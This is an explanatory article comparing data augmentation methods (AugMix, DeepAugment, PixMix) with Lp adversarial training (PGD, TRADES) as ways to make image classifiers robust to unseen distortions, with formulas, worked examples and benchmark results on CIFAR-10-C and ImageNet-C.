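# Data augmentation and adversarial training as defenses against unseen image distortions

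## Unseen distortions and two ways to prepare for them

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Classifiers that do well on clean photographs often do badly on photographs with distortions that barely trouble a person, such as snow, a dirty lens, heavy compression or a slight warp. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reported that the networks of the time had an error rate of 22% on ordinary test photographs and 64% on the same photographs after a range of such corruptions.

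An *unseen distortion* is a kind of image change that played no part in training the classifier under test. Developers can train on the distortions they expect, but they cannot list every distortion in advance. Some come from the weather or the camera. Others come from opponents, such as advertisers who alter an ad's pixels to get it past a blocker trained on last year's ads.

Researchers have two main ways of preparing a model for unseen distortions. *Data augmentation* means training on copies of the images altered in ways that do not depend on the model's mistakes. AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix are methods of making such copies. *Lp adversarial training* means computing, for each training image, a small pixel change that makes the current model do worse, and training on the result. With both methods, developers hope that training on one set of changes will also help the model handle others.

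### Images, losses and gradients

A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, though many papers rescale them to between 0 and 1. A thumbnail of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for photographs, holds 150,528.

The classifier uses a large number of adjustable parameters to turn this array into a probability for each class. A *loss* measures how wrong the answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

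A *gradient* is a list of slopes that measure how fast the loss rises or falls when each adjustable number changes slightly. During training, the developer computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

### Random and optimised snow

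Snow illustrates the difference between the two kinds of test. In a *random distortion*, every property of the snow is random, including where the flakes fall, how bright they are, and how thick the snowfall is. The tester generates the snow without using the model, then records how often the model is still right.

In an *optimised distortion*, the tester starts with scattered flakes and adjusts them to increase the model's loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to each flake's intensity shows which flakes to brighten and which to dim. The tester makes a small change, brings the result back within a preset limit if it exceeds it, and repeats these steps perhaps a hundred times. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The flakes still look like snow, but their pattern is now tuned to the weaknesses of that particular network.

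Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew this line formally, as average-case against worst-case performance. Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its true class:

- On random distortions, accuracy is the share of correct answers f(c(x)) = y over images x and over distortions c drawn from some distribution.
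- On optimised distortions, accuracy is the share of images for which f(A(x, δ)) = y holds for *every* allowed setting δ of the distortion A. One bad setting is enough to lose the image.

No search tries every setting, so a measured worst-case accuracy is really an upper bound: a better search might push it lower.

Optimised snow can reduce accuracy far more than random snow. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested both on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, using a sample of 1,000 images. The network classified 75.2% of the clean images correctly, 74.8% under random snow and 3.1% under optimised snow. Human raters answering multiple-choice questions got 95.4% of clean images and 90.0% of optimised snow images right. Multiple choice is easier than the network's task of picking among 1,000 classes, but the raters' accuracy shows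 that the objects were still recognisable. The effect of optimised snow also depends partly on the network it was tuned against. A small vision transformer, which has a different design, classified 55.5% of images correctly under snow optimised against ResNet-50, compared with 78.6% under random snow.

The 74.8% does not show that random snow is harmless, because those random flakes were only the starting point of the search, and the heavier corruptions behind the 64% error above are random too. The total amount of snow is also a poor guide to the damage. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2020) show that optimised flakes can be fainter than heavy random snowfall and still expose more errors. Scores from the two versions, both revisions of a paper that first appeared in 2019, cannot be compared because the versions use different sets of attacks and different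 scoring.

### Measuring the size of a change

Adversarial training needs a limit on how much pixel values may change, or the attacker could paint over the object. The limit is usually placed on an *Lp norm*, which measures the overall size of a list of changes. The two versions relevant here are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

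If the three pixels of a grey image change from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200, the differences are 3, −4 and 0. The L∞ norm of this change is 4, and the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If all three pixels instead increase by 4, the L∞ norm is still 4, but the L2 norm rises to about 6.9. If only the last pixel changes, by 5, both norms are 5.

The *radius*, written ε, is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. An L∞ radius of 4 permits only the first two changes above, and an L2 radius of 5 permits only the first and third. L∞ therefore allows many small changes at once, while L2 allows a larger change in one place if the changes elsewhere are smaller.

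Papers usually write an L∞ radius as a fraction of the full pixel range. Kaufmann and colleagues test ImageNet photographs with 4/255, or four steps out of 255, and 8/255 is customary for small images. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) shows a larger radius, with changes of up to 32 steps to a photograph of a black swan that a person still recognises but a standard network confidently misclassifies. L2 radii are easier to misread because some papers give them on the 0-to-1 scale and others on the 0-to-255 scale, where the same limit looks 255 times larger. On the 0-to-1 scale, an L2 radius of 5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image changes each value by a little over three steps.

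Fog easily exceeds these limits. If it blends every pixel equally with a pale grey of 220, a dark pixel at 40 becomes 130. That change of 90 steps is more than twenty times an L∞ radius of 4. A warp can change a pixel even more. If three pixels across a sharp edge have values of 0, 0 and 255, moving the edge by one pixel makes them 0, 255 and 255. The middle pixel changes by the full range, yet hardly anyone would notice.

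People recognise objects by outlines and by the relations between parts. Fog fades these and a gentle warp bends them, but both leave them largely in place. Kaufmann and colleagues found that raters still classified 92.0% of optimised warps correctly. An Lp norm, however, compares pixel values at fixed positions, so fog or a gentle warp can produce a large distance. A change that is small in Lp norm can also alter what a person sees, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

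It is therefore somewhat puzzling that Lp adversarial training should help with fog or snow at all. The standard formulation of adversarial training, introduced by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, offers a guarantee only for the set of changes that the trainer specified, and fog is far outside that set. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that common corruptions of small images had an L2 norm about ten times the radius of 0.1 that they used in training, so only experiments can show whether the training helps at that distance.

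### Keeping the test unseen

The comparison's only rule is that no distortion used in the test may appear in training. Otherwise, a network could score well on snow simply because snow had been added to its training images, and that score would be weak evidence of how it handles other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other blurs.

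They therefore let researchers train on any images they like, but discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it. Both versions of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* also reserve their optimised distortions for testing. The AugMix team removed five operations from its augmentations that overlapped with the test corruptions (contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image), and used no noise or blur.

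Augmentations that resemble the test distortions are much harder to exclude. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) trained a series of small networks, each on a single type of augmentation, and tested them all on motion blur, which was absent from training. The networks trained on geometric changes did far better than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did not improve on it. Geometric changes helped because the training procedure laid several shifted copies of a picture on top of one another, which looks like a blur. Similarly, the "solarize" operation puts bright pixels into an image, much as impulse noise does.

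To test how much the benefit of augmentation depends on its resemblance to the test distortions, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to the standard benchmark. They set the strength of these so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found both sets about equally hard (58.1% error on the old set, 57.7% on the new). Training with AugMix gave 49.2% error on the old set and 52.4% on the new, while DeepAugment and AugMix together gave 41.0% and 48.3%. The advantage over ordinary training shrank from about 9 percentage points to 5 for AugMix, and from about 17 to 9 for the combination. Resemblance seems to account for a good part of the gain, but by no means all of it.

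Kireev and colleagues see an advantage in adversarial training because it requires no guess about what the corruptions will look like. They were strict about avoiding augmentations that resemble the test corruptions, and for the plain adversarial runs they allowed only random flips and crops. However, they chose the training radius by its score on the same corruptions they then reported, which leaked information about the test into their set-up. They got the same outcome when they repeated the selection on a spare set of corruptions supplied by Hendrycks and Dietterich, but this is only partly reassuring because Mintun and colleagues note that the spare corruptions closely resemble the main ones.

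The rule that test corruptions must stay out of the training data is nearly impossible to enforce for models that learn from hundreds of millions of web images. The web is full of blurry, foggy and badly compressed pictures, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of the standard corruptions are no longer unseen for such models. They therefore invented stranger ones, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models match or beat the best human observers even on these, so exposure to the test corruptions probably does not fully explain the robustness of large models. That exposure does make their scores on the older benchmarks hard to interpret.

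### The datasets and the open questions

Most of the evidence comes from five datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-100 keeps every tenth ImageNet class, for experiments such as adversarial training that often require too much computation on the full set. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of random corruption, from noise and blur to snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images.

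Does data augmentation or adversarial training generalise better to unseen distortions? Kireev and colleagues surveyed the literature on random corruptions and found no consensus on whether adversarial training helps at all. They noted that earlier comparisons had mostly used published models without adjusting the perturbation radius. Another question is whether the benefits of the two approaches add up, or whether a model trained with one gains little from the other. Model size may also matter. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand optimised pixel changes than to classify clean images, so a ranking that holds for small networks may not hold for large ones.

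## How the training methods work

Training repeatedly takes a batch of labelled images and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on them. Data augmentation and Lp adversarial training both alter the images before this adjustment. Data augmentation alters each image at random, so training lowers the average loss over the random alterations. Lp adversarial training searches within a set Lp distance of the original image for the alteration that most raises the current network's loss, and trains the network on the result, which is close to the worst alteration in that range.

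### AugMix

AugMix alters images with simple operations, such as rotating them, shifting them, reducing the number of brightness levels ("posterize") or inverting the brightest pixels ("solarize"). Hendrycks and colleagues took the operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of edits that gives the best accuracy, but left out the five that overlap with ImageNet-C.

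The program makes each altered image in four steps:

1. Draw three operations at random, each at a random strength (a rotation might be 2° or −15°). Apply only the first, the first two, or all three in sequence, with equal probability. This is one chain.
2. Build three such chains, each starting from the original image.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and use them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
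4. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution. The final image is m times the original plus 1 − m times the average from step 3.

With the default setting in the paper's pseudocode, every split of the three weights is equally likely, and so is every value of m.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, the three chains turn it into 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.46. If m is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.476. The chains changed the pixel's value by up to 0.4, but the final value differs from the original by only 0.024.

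Earlier methods applied several edits in a row to get more variety, but this could quickly degrade the picture until it no longer looked realistic. AugMix gets its variety from random chains of edits, then averages the results to dilute the edits and keep the picture close to the original.

AugMix also changes the loss. For each original image, the program makes two altered copies and runs all three through the network, which gives three lists of class probabilities: p₀ for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for the copies. The loss is

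L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

where L is the usual cross-entropy, y is the true class and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three lists disagree:

JS(p₀; p₁; p₂) = ⅓ [KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)], with M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂) / 3

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over all classes of p × ln(p/q), and it is zero when the lists are the same.

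In a task with two classes, "cat" and "dog", the network might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.8 for one copy and 0.4 for the other. The average M is then 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The three KL terms are about 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and the divergence is their average, about 0.11. Most of it comes from the copy that the network classifies as "dog". The divergence cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas a plain KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single badly distorted copy could dominate the loss.

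Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of each component using a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave 26.9% error, a single random chain per image 17.0%, mixed chains 13.1%, and mixed chains with the consistency loss 11.2%. Applying a random chain to each image therefore accounts for most of the gain. Adding Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing does not always help.

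### DeepAugment

AugMix can only combine edits from a preset list. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which instead gets its distortions from neural networks that take an image and return an image. It uses two existing networks, EDSR and CAE. EDSR is a super-resolution network that turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. CAE is a compression network that converts an image into a compact code and then rebuilds it.

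These networks normally produce an image that looks much like their input, but DeepAugment deliberately alters the networks to distort it. It makes a random set of changes to a network's weights (the parameters learned in training), such as setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them. It also distorts the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, for instance by flipping them or reversing the sign of a random selection. The resulting image still shows the same object, but with strange colours and textures that no simple edit would produce.

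In the published pseudocode, the program has a 5% chance of drawing new weight distortions before each image, so each set of distorted weights processes about 20 images on average. The activation distortions change with every image. The program saves one distorted copy of the whole training set from EDSR and another from CAE to disk. The classifier then trains on the clean set and both copies together, which for ImageNet means about 3.8 million images instead of 1.28 million.

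The copies have to exist before training starts because EDSR and CAE process one image at a time here. If a whole batch went through one distorted network, every image in it would get the same distortion.

Hendrycks and colleagues also built Noise2Net, a variant that avoids this problem. It uses a small, untrained network with random weights. Each of its four blocks takes an input x and returns x + s · f(x), where f is a set of random filters and s is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The program draws new weights for every batch and gives each image its own filters, so it can distort images during training and needs no stored copies.

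On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, Noise2Net did about as well as EDSR and CAE together (57.6% against 57.8% error), so useful distortions evidently do not depend on a trained network. The choice of network still seems to matter for some tests. In a later comparison, *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that a classifier trained with Noise2Net made more errors on ImageNet-C than one trained with distorted EDSR.

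### PixMix

PixMix, the method that paper introduces, blends training photographs with pictures unrelated to the task. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 *feature visualisations* from a public collection by OpenAI. A feature visualisation is an image that a computer has adjusted until it strongly activates a chosen part of a neural network. These images typically show dense, repeating patterns.

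Fractals and feature visualisations were chosen for blending because they contain many shapes and contours. Random noise is unpredictable from pixel to pixel but contains neither. The fractals and feature visualisations also belong to none of the classes, so the blended image can keep the original photograph's label.

The program first applies one random editing operation to the photograph, with a probability of one half. It then picks a number of mixing rounds from 0 to 4. In each round, it adds or multiplies the current image with either a freshly edited copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection. All these choices are random. The program runs two rounds on average, and about one image in ten is left unchanged.

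Additive mixing is a weighted sum, and multiplicative mixing resembles a geometric mean, with the weights as exponents. The weights need not add up to 1 in either method. In a simplified example, a photograph pixel of 0.5 has weight 0.7 and a fractal pixel of 0.8 has weight 0.4. Addition gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.67, and multiplication gives 0.5^0.7 × 0.8^0.4, or about 0.56. If the fractal pixel is nearly black, at 0.01, addition gives 0.35 but multiplication gives only 0.10. The fractal's dark lines therefore show strongly in the photograph after multiplication, but only faintly after addition.

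In PixMix, the mixing contributes more than the fractals and feature visualisations that are mixed in. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, ordinary training gave 50.0% error. Mixing photographs only with edited copies of themselves reduced this to 34.1%, and adding the fractals and feature visualisations reduced it to 30.5%. Using ordinary photographs from the web as the mixing set instead gave 34.5%.

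In *MoireDB*, Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) replaced PixMix's fractals and feature visualisations with moiré images, the rippled patterns that appear when fine regular patterns overlap. They did so because some of the fractals are under copyright, feature visualisations require networks already trained on a large dataset, and the supply of both is limited. A formula draws rings whose brightness rises and falls with distance from a random centre, and each moiré image overlays one to three of these ring patterns. They generated 14,230 images to match the number of fractals and left the rest of PixMix unchanged.

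The moiré images gave 9.4% error on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 10.8% for fractals and 9.5% for feature visualisations. On the corrupted CIFAR-100 images, they gave slightly higher error than feature visualisations (30.9% against 30.3%). They seem to be an adequate substitute on small images, although they helped less than fractals or feature visualisations against optimised pixel changes.

### Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

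Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with a search. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its class, and δ for the change to the pixels. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change within radius ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for parameters that keep this loss low. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

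No practical method solves the inner problem exactly, so the program approximates it with PGD. It starts from a random change within the radius and repeats the following update K times:

δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) ]

For an L∞ limit, the program uses only the sign of each slope in the gradient ∇L, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π brings any change that exceeds the radius back within it. The program also keeps all values within the valid range for an image.

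For small images, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. Suppose a pixel value is 120, the random start moves it to 125, and the loss rises as the value increases. The first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, which is above the limit of 128, so the projection sets it to 128. It stays there unless a later gradient points the other way. Seven steps can move a pixel up to 14 units, and the permitted range, from 112 to 128, is 16 units wide.

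An L2 limit requires a different step and projection. The program moves along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, so pixels with larger gradients change more. If the length of the total change exceeds the limit's radius, the program shrinks the whole change in proportion. For example, with a radius of 5, changes of 6 and 8 in two values have a combined length of 10, so the projection halves them to 3 and 4.

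After the last step, the program computes the loss on the altered images and updates the parameters once. The next batch needs a new search because the network has changed. Danskin's theorem partly justifies this procedure. If the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, the gradient at that maximum can be used to lower the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily during training.

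They also tested whether PGD finds changes close to the most damaging ones possible. For each of several test images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different changes, but the final losses were very similar. This suggests that one run usually does about as well as many. The test cannot rule out a rare, much more damaging change that gradients do not lead to.

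The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation than PGD because it takes one full-size step, from x to x + ε · sign(∇L). Training with FGSM can fail at large radii, where Mądry and colleagues found that networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes it produces but had no resistance to PGD. At small radii, the loss is nearly linear within the permitted range, so one step lands near where PGD would. Kireev and colleagues therefore used single steps for most of their experiments and switched to ten-step PGD only for L∞ radii of 8/255 and 10/255.

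### Choosing the norm and the radius

The norm determines which changes the network is trained on. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to adapt trained networks, tests with limits it describes as standard: 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1 (the sum of all absolute changes), with pixel values between 0 and 1. These limits permit very different attacks. On a 224 × 224 image, the L∞ limit lets all 150,528 values change by four steps out of 255. The L2 limit allows only about 1.3 steps if the attacker spreads the change evenly. The L1 limit allows hardly any change if spread evenly, but an attacker could change 75 values from 0 to 1.

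A larger radius prepares the network for stronger attacks of the same type but makes the training task harder. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks fail to learn the task and assign every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify clean images.

The best radius also depends on the kind of test the network will face, so choosing one involves a guess. Kireev and colleagues found that, against random corruptions of small images, a radius of 1/255 worked much better than the usual 8/255, which did no better than ordinary training.

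### TRADES

The standard min-max objective trains on altered images and has no separate term for clean ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES that includes both. They start by splitting the errors that a network makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

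The natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share of clean images that it classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary, where its answer switches from one class to another.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

In this formula, f(x) and f(x′) are the network's lists of class probabilities for the clean and altered images. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image and protects clean accuracy. The second term penalizes any change in the prediction under attack. Zhang and colleagues allow other measures of disagreement in the second term and write its weight as 1/λ, but later papers commonly use KL and call the weight β. Zhang and colleagues recommended a weight of 6 for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026), a paper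 on faster adversarial training, still uses that value with ten PGD steps.

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. Standard adversarial training uses only the attacked image, so its loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. In TRADES, the loss on the clean image is about 0.11, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.23, which becomes 1.36 when multiplied by a weight of 6. This penalty is large even though the network classifies both images correctly.

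TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise to the image before the first PGD step. Without the noise, the search would start at the original image, where the two predictions are identical. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and PGD would have no direction in which to move.

The TRADES loss, like the AugMix loss, combines an ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for differences between the model's predictions on the clean image and on altered copies of it. AugMix generates these copies randomly, while TRADES finds them by search. Neither penalty uses the image's label, and Zhang and colleagues note that the TRADES penalty could therefore also use unlabelled images.

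In experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained with the standard min-max objective had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 47.0% under a 20-step attack with an L∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). A network trained using TRADES with a weight of 6 had accuracies of 84.9% and 56.6%. Compared with the min-max objective, TRADES raised natural error by about 2 percentage points and lowered boundary error by about 12.

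The weight controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and raising it has diminishing returns. On a smaller network, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points but raised accuracy under attack by only 6 more.

Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which no method could avoid such a trade-off. A line is divided into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes, each as wide as the attack radius. A perfect classifier gets every point right, but every point is within reach of a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker can make it misclassify all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. The trade-off can be smaller on real datasets. On handwritten digits,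 where classes are easier to separate, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

### Requirements, cost and clean accuracy

Each method needs some knowledge in advance. AugMix needs a carefully chosen list of edits that do not change the correct answer. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, swapping an image's colours makes one kind of bird look like another. DeepAugment needs image-to-image networks, unless the trainer uses Noise2Net. PixMix needs a collection of pictures, but its other settings matter little. When Hendrycks and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds and the mixing strength, the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images stayed between 30.5% and 31.6%. Adversarial training needs a norm, a radius, a number of steps and a step size, and the radius matters a great deal.

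The methods differ more widely in how much computation they need. In ordinary training, each image goes through the network once forwards, to get the prediction, and once backwards, to get the gradient. PixMix leaves this unchanged and adds about two image edits. AugMix makes six edits on average, and up to nine, for each altered copy. Its consistency loss also requires the network to process three images instead of one, which at least triples the memory needed for each batch. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues left out the consistency loss when they compared AugMix with PixMix, so they tested a weaker version than the original. DeepAugment does most of its extra work before training, when every image passes once through EDSR and once through CAE. Trainers can reuse the saved copies for any number of classifiers.

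Adversarial training with K steps needs K extra forward and backward passes for every batch, plus the usual one for updating the parameters. Training therefore takes about eight times as much computation with seven steps, and about eleven times as much with ten. Zhang and colleagues likewise put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold, although they cite newer algorithms that avoid most of it. The single-step training that Kireev and colleagues used only doubles the computation. Tuning the radius adds more, because each value tried requires a complete training run.

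The table shows clean accuracy. Figures are comparable within a row but not between rows, since the studies used different networks and training schedules.

| Study | Images | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix | CIFAR-10, mean of four networks | 94.6% | AugMix 94.9% | 82.7% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepAugment | ImageNet | 76.1% | AugMix 77.5%, DeepAugment 76.7%, both 75.8% | L∞ 4/255: 53.8% |
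| Hendrycks and colleagues, PixMix | ImageNet | 76.1% | PixMix 77.4% | L∞ 8/255: 54.5%, L2: 62.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | – | L∞ 8/255: 87.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | – | TRADES, weight 1: 88.6%, weight 6: 84.9% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | – | L∞ 1/255: 93.3%, L2 0.1: 93.6% |
| Kireev and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 86.6% | – | L∞, tuned radius: 86.5%, L2, tuned radius: 86.3% |

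Augmentation leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged or raises it slightly. PixMix's gain may come partly from longer training, because the team started with an already trained network and trained it for 90 more passes through the data. Cutout also reached 77.4% in that comparison.

Adversarial training at the customary radii lowers accuracy by about 7 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 on ImageNet with an L∞ limit. The radius is not the only factor, since the ImageNet network trained at 4/255 was no more accurate than the one trained at 8/255. The DeepAugment team took its network ready-made from a study of fast adversarial training, so the training recipe may explain the difference. The small radii that Kireev and colleagues selected lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on ImageNet-100. Adversarial training therefore need not cause the large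 losses in the other rows, but a network trained at a small radius was not trained on the larger pixel changes that a stronger attacker would use.

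## Tests with random distortions

Data augmentation has worked better than adversarial training against random distortions. Networks trained with AugMix or DeepAugment make far fewer errors than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The effect of Lp adversarial training has ranged from a moderate gain to severe harm, depending on the images, the perturbation radius and the type of corruption.

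### Scoring

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are fixed collections with 75 distorted versions of every test image, so all networks face the same ones. On CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually average the error rate (or the accuracy) over all 75. On ImageNet-C, they often report the *mean corruption error* (mCE), which compares a network with AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. For each corruption c, they calculate

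CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates on c at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates on c at the five severities)

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, report accuracies that can be used to calculate these ratios. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of the images and an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 70.7%, so the ResNet-50 has a CE of 70.7/88.6, or 80%. Under brightness changes, the error rates were 56.5% and 32.0%, for a CE of 57%. This ResNet-50's mCE of about 77 is not its error rate, which averages 61% on the corrupted images.

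### AugMix on small images

In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on CIFAR-10 and measured their error on CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 26.2% | 11.2% |
| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 27.0% | 10.9% |
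| Mean | 29.0% | 27.2% | 12.5% |

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix more than halved the error of every network, while adversarial training lowered it by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-100-C, the mean error was 55.6% with ordinary training, 55.2% with adversarial training and 38.3% with AugMix, and adversarial training increased the error of two of the four networks.

Adversarial training made the networks less sensitive to corruption, but it lowered their average error on corrupted images only slightly because they were worse at classifying clean ones. The adversarially trained networks misclassified 17.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, and the corruptions added about 10 points to that error. For ordinary networks, the corruptions added about 24 points to a clean error of 5.4%. For AugMix networks, the corruptions added about 7 points to a clean error of 5.1%.

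Not every augmentation method helps. On CIFAR-10-C, Cutout gave a mean error of 30.2%, and CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another image, gave 30.3%. Both are slightly worse than ordinary training and clearly worse than adversarial training. Mixup reached 23.5%, and AutoAugment, without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions, reached 26.0%. The large lead on this benchmark is therefore specific to AugMix rather than shared by all random augmentation methods.

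AugMix also made predictions steadier. Hendrycks and colleagues used short clips in which a distortion changes slightly from frame to frame, such as a gradual brightening, and counted how often the predicted class changed between neighbouring frames. On the ImageNet version of this test, AugMix reduced the rate of these changes from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's rate.

### AugMix and DeepAugment on ImageNet-C

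The DeepAugment paper compares the methods on full-size photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, including an existing network adversarially trained with an L∞ radius of 4/255. In the table, the first column of figures gives the error rate on clean images, and the others give error rates relative to AlexNet's.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation |
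|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 76.7 | 80 | 78 | 66 | 71 | 77 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 67 | 59 | 65 | 57 | 60 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 49 | 65 | 58 | 61 | 48 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 48 | 43 |
| L∞ adversarial | 46.2% | 94.0 | 91 | 92 | 118 | 111 | 72 |

DeepAugment helps most with noise and pixelation, and AugMix with motion blur and zoom blur. This may be why using both works better than using either alone. Pretraining the same network on about ten times as many labelled images gave an mCE of 65.8, roughly the same as AugMix.

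The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The exceptions were pixelation and glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. On fog, contrast and brightness, it made more errors than AlexNet. But the adversarially trained network also misclassified 46% of clean photographs, nearly twice the ordinary network's error rate, so it was unlikely to do well on damaged ones. These results cannot separate the effect of adversarial training in general from that of this particular radius and training recipe.

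### Real blur and other real changes

ImageNet-C uses simulated corruptions, so gains on it might not carry over to photographs with real defects. To check this for blur, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects plus the word "blurry". They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes and compared the error on these with the average error on four simulated blurs.

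| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
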